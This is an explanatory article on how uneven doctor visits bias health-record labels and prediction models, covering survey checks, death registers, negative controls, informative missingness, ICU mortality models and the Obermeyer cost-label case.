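The outcome used for testing also changed which anaemia model looked best. The researchers compared models trained on different outcomes. The model trained to predict diagnoses in the next five years ranked first when they scored the models against later diagnoses, and last when they used haemoglobin at enrolment. A developer with only the diagnoses would have chosen the model that was worst at finding people with low haemoglobin.

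This reversal was smaller for kidney disease, and for diabetes the two models were about equally good at detecting high HbA1c. Within five years, doctors diagnosed 81% of people with undiagnosed diabetes-range HbA1c, but only 31% of those with undiagnosed low haemoglobin. Later diagnoses are therefore a reasonable substitute for a blood test in diabetes but a poor one in anaemia.

One blood test can be misleading, however. Among people with low haemoglobin who were still undiagnosed when UK Biobank tested them again a few years later, only 26% still had a low value. Some of the missed cases were therefore temporary or borderline. But the gap between the models grew when the researchers counted only haemoglobin below 11 g/dL as low, so borderline results don't explain the gap.

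Few health systems can test everyone, but they can test a random sample of people who seldom visit. A reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 cases, which means testing about 1,000 of these people if prevalence is 10%, or 10,000 if it is 1%. Testing only the patients the model flags would cost less, but it wouldn't show how many cases the model missed. People who avoid doctors may also refuse the test, so those who accept may not be representative. UK Biobank's volunteers, for example, are healthier and less deprived than the general population.

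Surveys are a cheaper way to check the record. In the example, a survey of both groups would find the disease in 10% of each, while a model trained on the record would predict average risks of 2.0% and 7.4%. The comparison doesn't require linking the survey to individual records, but it can't show whether the model ranks people correctly.

Conderino and colleagues compared their New York records with two national surveys. Diabetes prevalence among adults aged 18 to 44 was 3.1% in the records, close to the national estimate of about 3%, so comparing prevalence alone would not have shown a problem. But the link between asthma and diabetes in the records was very different from the link in the surveys.

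| Source | Odds ratio between asthma and diabetes |
|---|---|
| Health records, unadjusted for visits | 3.01 |
| Health records, adjusted for number of visits | 1.42 |
| National telephone survey | 1.23 |
| National survey with blood tests | 1.38 |

All four estimates account for age, sex, obesity and similar factors. Treating patients with too little data as missing instead of healthy gave an odds ratio of 1.79.

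The surveys have limitations too. The telephone survey asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had diabetes, so it also missed undiagnosed cases. The survey with blood tests could find them, but it was small, with a margin of error from 1.01 to 1.91. Both surveys covered the whole country, while the records came from one medical centre whose patients may be more likely to have several illnesses.

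Death registers, which don't depend on visits, avoid most of these problems. Sunog and colleagues matched their patients to the Massachusetts register by name, birth date, sex and postcode. Among the 3,638 patients with a match, the hospital record lacked the death for 42.9% of those without a primary care doctor in the network and 25.6% of those with one. A model trained on deaths in the hospital record would treat many dead patients as survivors. The register corrects that, but it is less reliable for deaths from particular diseases, because the cause of death on a certificate depends on what doctors knew.

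### Insurance claims and well-captured patients

Insurance claims can add diagnoses from other clinics and hospitals. Merola, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing an Algorithm for the Identification of Patients with High Data-Continuity*, linked Medicare claims to the records of 264,099 people aged 65 or over in two care networks. They measured what share of each person's care appeared in the network's record, then built a formula to estimate that share for patients without claims.

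The formula adds points for signs of regular care. A recorded body mass index adds 0.26, five or more doctor's visits add 0.20, and a flu or pneumonia vaccination adds 0.07. For example, a white woman aged 70 who has all three, sees the same doctor repeatedly, and has one diagnosis and one drug on file gets an estimate of 0.64. If she had come once and had only a diagnosis and a drug on file, her estimate would be 0.14. Merola and colleagues counted 0.6 or more as well captured, and the formula separated people above and below this cutoff with an AUROC of 0.93.

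Among the fifth of patients with the highest estimates, the average difference between the network's record and the combined record across 40 common diseases and drugs was about a quarter as large as among everyone else. Researchers without claims data can therefore limit a study to these patients and trust the recorded outcomes more.

But claims contain only diagnoses that someone made. Everyone in the 10,000-person example uses one clinic, so claims would add no diagnoses, and 400 of the 500 ill people who seldom visit would still count as healthy. Claims also cover only insured people. Merola and colleagues started with about two million Medicare members who had a full year of coverage, and 377,163 of them had any contact with the network in that time. People who saw no doctor at all could not enter the study.

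Limiting a study to patients whose records capture most of their care removes mostly the people whose results are in doubt. A patient can get a low estimate of capture because she uses another hospital or because she rarely sees any doctor, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Merola and colleagues found that the patients they kept were about as ill as the others, judging by insurance claims, but that comparison leaves out illnesses that no doctor had found.

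Sunog and colleagues compared two rules for choosing patients, and requiring a primary care doctor in the network kept a healthier and more typical group than requiring many visits. The share of missing deaths was about the same among patients with a primary care doctor (25.6%) and the tenth of patients with the most visits (25.4%). But the frequent visitors had death rates well above those of the state's population, because many of them visited often due to serious illness. The rates of patients with a primary care doctor were close to the state's.

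Sunog and colleagues compared dementia diagnoses among people who started metformin and people who started another type of diabetes drug. Limiting the study to patients with a primary care doctor cut it from 54,638 people to 17,112. The rate of dementia diagnoses on metformin was 0.87 times the rate on the other drugs among all patients, and 0.76 times among those with a primary care doctor. The margins of error overlap, and the change could come from better records, different patients, or chance.

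As an extra check, researchers can test the model on patients whose records capture their care well, but the results may not apply to people who seldom visit, whose records also contain less data.

### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is a condition that has no plausible link to the disease under study but whose diagnosis depends on doctor visits to the same degree. If a supposed cause of dementia also seems to cause unrelated conditions, the explanation may be that it changes how often people see a doctor.

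*The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease* (Xie, Eyting and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to study a vaccine, not a prediction model. Wales began offering a shingles vaccine in September 2013. People who had just turned 80 were not eligible, while those who turned 80 shortly afterwards were eligible for a year. The two groups were almost the same age, but 45.9% of the slightly younger group were vaccinated, compared with none of the older group.

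Among 282,557 people with no record of memory problems, being eligible for the shingles vaccine lowered the share diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment over nine years by 1.5 percentage points. Differences in detection could explain some of this reduction. Vaccinated people get shingles less often, so they may see doctors less often, which would give doctors fewer chances to notice memory problems.

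The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the ten most common causes of disability and death among older people in Wales, and for preventive care use. They found no significant effects except on dementia. They did this mainly to rule out another health programme with the same birthday cut-off, but a large change in how often doctors examined people should also have affected some of these outcomes. The result for mild cognitive impairment held when they adjusted for health service use and when they included only people who often visited primary care.

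These controls are weaker evidence against detection bias than they seem. Many of the leading causes of death are serious diseases that doctors seldom miss, while mild cognitive impairment is easy to overlook, so a modest fall in visits could reduce diagnoses of the impairment without affecting diagnoses of those diseases. Deaths are better evidence because counting them doesn't depend on a doctor making a diagnosis. Among the 14,350 people who already had dementia, eligibility lowered deaths from any cause by 6.5 percentage points.

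### Applying the idea to a prediction score

Researchers can test a diabetes model for detection bias by checking whether its scores, without any changes to the model, also predict unrelated conditions. These control conditions should be ones that doctors often notice during visits for something else, such as earwax or mild hay fever. A broken wrist would be a poor choice because nearly everyone with one goes to a doctor. Researchers should choose several control conditions before they see any results, count only first diagnoses after the index date, and leave out people who already had the condition on record.

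Hay fever is such a control in the 10,000-person example because it is unrelated to the disease and just as easy to miss at each visit. Suppose doctors record it during the same period as the disease. The table shows how well three models predict it.

| Model's inputs | AUROC against recorded disease | AUROC against true disease | AUROC against recorded hay fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit group | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
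| Blood test | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Blood test and visit group | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The model that uses both the blood test and visits appears most accurate when tested against recorded diagnoses. But it also predicts hay fever, which the blood test can't predict, so part of its score comes from visits.

Using visits can improve a model even when its AUROC for hay fever is above 0.5. In the version of the example where 15% of frequent visitors and 5% of rare visitors are ill, the same kind of model has an AUROC of 0.66 for hay fever. But visits now help predict illness, and using them raises the AUROC against the true disease from 0.70 to 0.74.

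Comparing the recorded rates of two conditions can help separate differences in illness from differences in detection. In that version, doctors record the disease in 553 frequent visitors and 50 rare visitors, a ratio of about 11. They record hay fever, which is equally common in both groups, in 738 frequent visitors and 200 rare visitors, a ratio of about 3.7. Dividing 11 by 3.7 gives about 3, the true ratio of illness between the groups.

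The calculation works only if hay fever is as hard to detect as the disease and equally common in both groups. If doctors had a 50% chance of recording hay fever at each visit, the ratio for hay fever would be about 2, and the same division would suggest that frequent visitors were 5.6 times as likely to be ill. Several controls, some easier to miss than others, give a range of estimates. A control that leads people to see a doctor more often would make the estimate too low.

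## Should a model be allowed to use the pattern of care?

Visits partly reflect illness, so removing them from a model can discard real information. Some researchers therefore want models to use the number and timing of visits and tests. Others expect these signals to stop predicting well as soon as doctors change their habits.

### The case for using it

Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, reviewed 36 articles on methods that let a prediction model use which measurements a record contains and when staff took them, and recommend that researchers consider these methods. Uneven visits distort an odds ratio, but a developer who only needs accurate predictions can use them if they help. For example, a doctor's decision to order a test may reflect the patient's colour or breathing, which nobody entered in the record.

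Most of the articles (24 of 36) turn the pattern into an extra input. Suppose a model predicts death in intensive care from blood pressure, which every patient has on file, and bilirubin, a substance that builds up when the liver fails, which only some have. With a presence marker, the model becomes:

log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁ × bilirubin + β₂ × blood pressure + γ × (1 if bilirubin is missing, otherwise 0)

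γ measures how much the lack of a test changes the risk. If doctors skip the test in patients who look well, γ is negative. Developers can replace the marker with the number of bilirubin tests or the time between them. These inputs are easy to add, but a simple count may not show a sudden rise in monitoring.

Other developers build a separate model for each combination of available data. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) tested this on 678 injured patients, 147 of whom had severe trauma. Information on mental state and low blood oxygen was missing more often in the severe cases, perhaps because staff had more urgent things to do. The separate models predicted best overall, but did worse on rare combinations because they had few patients to learn from.

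More complex methods assume that a patient's hidden state of health affects both the outcome and how often staff take measurements. A joint model has one equation for the outcome and another for the measurements, and the two share a term specific to each patient. If staff measure a patient more often than expected, that term changes, and so does the predicted risk. These models are slow to fit, and Sisk and colleagues cite two comparisons in which they predicted little better than simple summaries of repeated measurements.

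The review covers only patterns in the inputs, not whether doctors recorded the outcome. It therefore gives more support for using healthcare contact to predict death than to predict a diagnosis that depends on visits.

### The case against using it

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, considers a general practice where many patients have no cholesterol result because their doctor saw no need for one. A model could learn that a missing result is a good sign. But if doctors then find out that the model uses cholesterol, they may start measuring it in everyone.

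To show the effect, Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with two risk factors. Doctors could measure one, while the other never appeared in the record but influenced which patients they measured. About 34% of patients had the outcome, and about half had a measurement, mostly those at higher risk. Groenwold trained a model with a presence marker on these patients, then applied it to another 20,000 under four measuring habits. The table also shows a model that used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with a plausible value estimated from the patient's other data.

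| Whom doctors measure once the model is in use | AUROC, presence marker | Average risk from the marker model | AUROC, multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patient as before | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low | 0.622 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high | 0.663 |
| A random half | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low | 0.663 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low | not tested |

When measurement habits stayed the same, the marker model did better than a model trained and tested on complete data, which scored 0.663. It did better because the decision to measure a patient was informative about the hidden risk factor.

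The drop to 0.541 is what we would expect if the model ranks every unmeasured patient below every measured one. When doctors measure a random half, there are four equally common kinds of pair:

- If both patients have a measurement, the model ranks 66.3% of pairs correctly.
- If only the case has one, it is always right.
- If only the non-case has one, it is always wrong.
- If neither has one, the patients tie, which counts as 50%.

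The average is 54.1%. The model also overestimates risk when doctors measure everyone, because it learned what a given value meant in patients who doctors already thought were at risk.

The simulation overstates how well multiple imputation would work in practice. With half the values missing, its AUROC (0.663) is the same as with complete data because the imputation used each patient's outcome, which is unknown when making a real prediction. Filling the gaps with the average value and using no marker would give an AUROC of about 0.60 in this simulation. Roughly half of the marker model's fall from 0.663 to 0.541 therefore comes from having less data, and the rest from misinterpreting the missing values.

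Groenwold used one artificial dataset and drastic changes in measurement habits, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is in real hospitals. How much these habits change may depend on how doctors use the model. If software flags high-risk patients automatically, doctors may not know which inputs it uses and may keep measuring as before. A paper score chart lists its inputs, so doctors are more likely to collect them.

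Sisk and colleagues accept much of this argument. They warn that a model's predictions could make staff monitor a patient more closely, and that the extra monitoring could then raise the next prediction. Hospital rules can also change what a missing value means. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* gives the example of a hospital that requires nurses to tick a box for every routine check, which could make a previously informative pattern useless. The two sides mainly disagree about how stable doctors' habits are, and that depends on where and how people will use the model.

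### Patients already in care

The case for using the pattern of care is strongest when a hospital wants to rank its own patients by risk of death. Death doesn't depend on how often doctors examined someone, and the model runs where its developers trained it.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) compared three models that predict death in hospital for patients who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. The models were trained on 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital. The first used mainly the latest value of each measurement, the second added trends and variability, and the third also added how often and when staff took the measurements. On 21,682 later patients from the same hospital, their AUROCs were 0.849, 0.870 and 0.876. Adding the pattern of care therefore helped, but less than adding trends and variability.

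Using the pattern can also improve care. CONCERN is an early warning system that gives hospital patients hourly risk scores. Its inputs include how often and when nurses assess patients, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Nurses often record their worries, but colleagues rarely look at those entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which describes the ideas behind the system.

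Researchers tested CONCERN in a randomised trial in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units that used it, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial compared the whole system with usual care, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the pattern of nurses' assessments and how much from having an extra alert. The trial lasted a year, which may be too short for nurses to change how they chart in response to the scores.

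CONCERN also shows that detecting a nurse's suspicion can be useful if the warning reaches someone who may not know about it, such as a doctor on another floor.

Hospitals still need to check a model after they start using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's original sepsis model before any independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of noticing these error rates.

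### Moving the model to another hospital

Pike also tested the three Boston models on 43,878 patients at 204 other US hospitals.

| Inputs | Same hospital, later patients | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and measurement pattern | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The trends still helped at the other hospitals, but the measurement pattern no longer did. Adding it improved predictions in 48% of the hospitals, about what we would expect by chance.

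When Pike trained the models on patients from many hospitals, however, the pattern of care improved predictions at hospitals left out of the training data and in Boston. It did so even with only 7,762 training patients, so the gain didn't come from having more data. The models may have learned which habits mean the same thing in most hospitals. But the groups also differed in their patients and in how hospitals recorded data, so the variety of hospitals may not be the only reason for the gain.

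These were intensive care patients, whom staff monitor constantly, and the outcome was death. A model that predicts a recorded diagnosis has an additional problem when it moves to a new hospital, because doctors there may find the disease more or less often.

A developer who plans to move a model should decide early how it will handle missing values in use. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) recommends making this decision first, then choosing methods for training and testing that match it. For example, if doctors will have to enter every value before they get a prediction, a score from test data with markers showing which values were recorded doesn't measure how well the model will perform.

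### Screening people who seldom come

Screening is meant to find illness that doctors would otherwise miss, and a model that uses visits as an input can select the wrong people for it. Suppose the clinic in the original 10,000-person example can screen 1,200 people with a test that detects every case. The model that uses blood results and visits ranks the 1,200 frequent visitors with a high blood result first, and 300 of them are ill. Doctors would find the disease in 221 of these 300 during their six visits without screening, so screening adds 79 diagnoses.

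The 1,200 rare visitors with a high result also include 300 ill people, but doctors would find only 60 of them without screening. Screening this group therefore adds 240 diagnoses. A model that uses only the blood result would choose about equally from both groups and add about 160 diagnoses. Yet the model that uses visits has the higher AUROC when measured against recorded diagnoses (0.76 compared with 0.69).

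Many patients who rarely visit a clinic have no blood result on file. Zink and colleagues identified more new diabetes cases among people with poor access to care by using illnesses that patients reported themselves. They also suggest using visit history as a sign of poor access. A clinic could use the visit count to decide whom to invite for a test, without including it in the risk model.

### When cost stood in for need

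The best-known case of mistaking care received for care needed involved the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that helped US health systems choose patients for extra support with complex illnesses. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Cost, like a visit count, reflects the care people receive, which may be less than they need.

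The study included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Black patients had more active chronic illnesses on average (1.9 compared with 1.2) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 compared with 4.9). Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year.

The program automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for extra support. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the selected group instead of 17.7%.

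The program's predictions were well calibrated for cost in both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the program would therefore have passed a conventional validation.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

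Later researchers have looked for ways to catch such labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same problem. Using 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), the method could identify the least biased label among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illnesses.

Counting chronic illnesses doesn't remove detection bias, though, so people who seldom see a doctor would still get scores that are too low.

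### Why deleting the visit count is not enough

Deleting the number of visits may not keep information about healthcare contact out of a model. In the 10,000-person example, ten minor complaints replaced the visit count almost completely. Other inputs can reveal contact in less obvious ways.

The highest or lowest value on record depends partly on how often a patient is measured. Suppose a woman's systolic blood pressure averages 130, and single readings vary around that with a standard deviation of 10. A single reading will average 130, the highest of six about 143, and the highest of twelve about 146. A model that uses the highest reading of the past year would therefore treat her as less healthy if she visited more often.

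Missing values also reveal visits and doctors' decisions. Software often needs a number in every field, so developers may enter −1 when nobody ran a test. Shahin and colleagues point out that this code records the decision not to order the test. If doctors order lactate tests mainly when they suspect sepsis, a model can use the lactate field as a sign of their suspicion, even if the lactate level itself adds no information.

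The spacing of entries has the same effect. A model that receives dates, or the patient's age at each entry, can calculate how often the patient visited.

### Ways to limit the signal

One option is to cap the data, for example by using only each patient's six most recent visits. Those visits might cover six months for one patient and six years for another, so their spacing still shows who comes often. Patients with fewer than six visits also remain easy to recognise.

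A strict cap also discards useful information. In the version of the 10,000-person example where a code for a risk factor is the only input, the model had an AUROC of 0.64 against recorded diagnoses and 0.59 against the true disease. Keeping only one visit per person lowered both to 0.54. This removed the bias, but it also removed more than half of the model's margin above chance for the true disease.

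Pike's results show how much the timing of measurements helps prediction when the amount of data is equal. Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, either at random or spread across the 48 hours, and scored the models with log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Spreading the measurements out, rather than keeping them at random, lowered the log loss by 0.043 for the model that used the measurement pattern, but by only 0.007 for the model that used trends. When Pike retrained the models on a random quarter of the measurements, adding the pattern still helped as much as it had with full records.

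Another option is to fill in missing values the same way for everyone. If a developer gives every untested patient the average HbA1c, say 5.83%, a flexible model can learn that exactly 5.83% means "not tested". Shahin and colleagues show that a filled-in value hides the ordering decision only if it comes from the same distribution as the tested patients' results. But doctors tend to test sicker people, so this gives healthier people the results of sicker ones. Values drawn this way can also reveal the ordering decision when a model uses several tests together. For example, haemoglobin and the share of red cells in the blood normally rise and fall together, so a mismatch would suggest that the values were filled in.

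A third option is to use only tests that nearly everyone gets. Hospitals do a complete blood count on almost every patient they admit, so having one reveals little about what the doctor suspected. Repeat tests are less routine, so a developer would have to use only the first count. This approach works less well outside hospitals, where few tests are universal.

These methods change only the inputs, so the model still learns from records that lack a diagnosis for many ill people who seldom visit. It can also use age, insurance or postcode to predict who will visit often, and so who will get a diagnosis.

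### Claims about early biological signs

A researcher who claims that a model has found early biological signs of a disease has to rule out the pattern of care as the explanation. Shahin and colleagues show that a relationship isn't necessarily biological just because it holds at several hospitals, despite the common argument that biology is the same everywhere while doctors' habits differ.

In their example, a model flags patients as likely to have sepsis and is wrong about 10% of patients at both hospitals. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it. The only difference is that 30% of patients have sepsis at one hospital and 70% at the other. As a result, 79% of flagged patients have sepsis at the first hospital and 95% at the second. The death rates among flagged patients are therefore 67.6% and 77.3%, although the biology is the same.

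A researcher who saw only the flags and deaths could not tell whether the hospitals had different patients or gave different care. Differences in care can also cancel out, making the flag appear to mean the same thing at both hospitals. Doctors at different hospitals may also have similar habits because they follow the same guidelines, so a signal that comes from their decisions could work in many places.

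Better measurements could settle the question, but more records of the same kind would not. If both hospitals gave every patient an accurate sepsis test, researchers could compare death rates among people who really had sepsis. Two less accurate tests would also be enough if, among other conditions, their errors were independent and equally common at both hospitals. Researchers could also change which tests doctors order, for example by introducing a new testing rule at different hospitals at different times. If the model's predictions change when the rule does, they depend at least partly on what doctors decide to measure.
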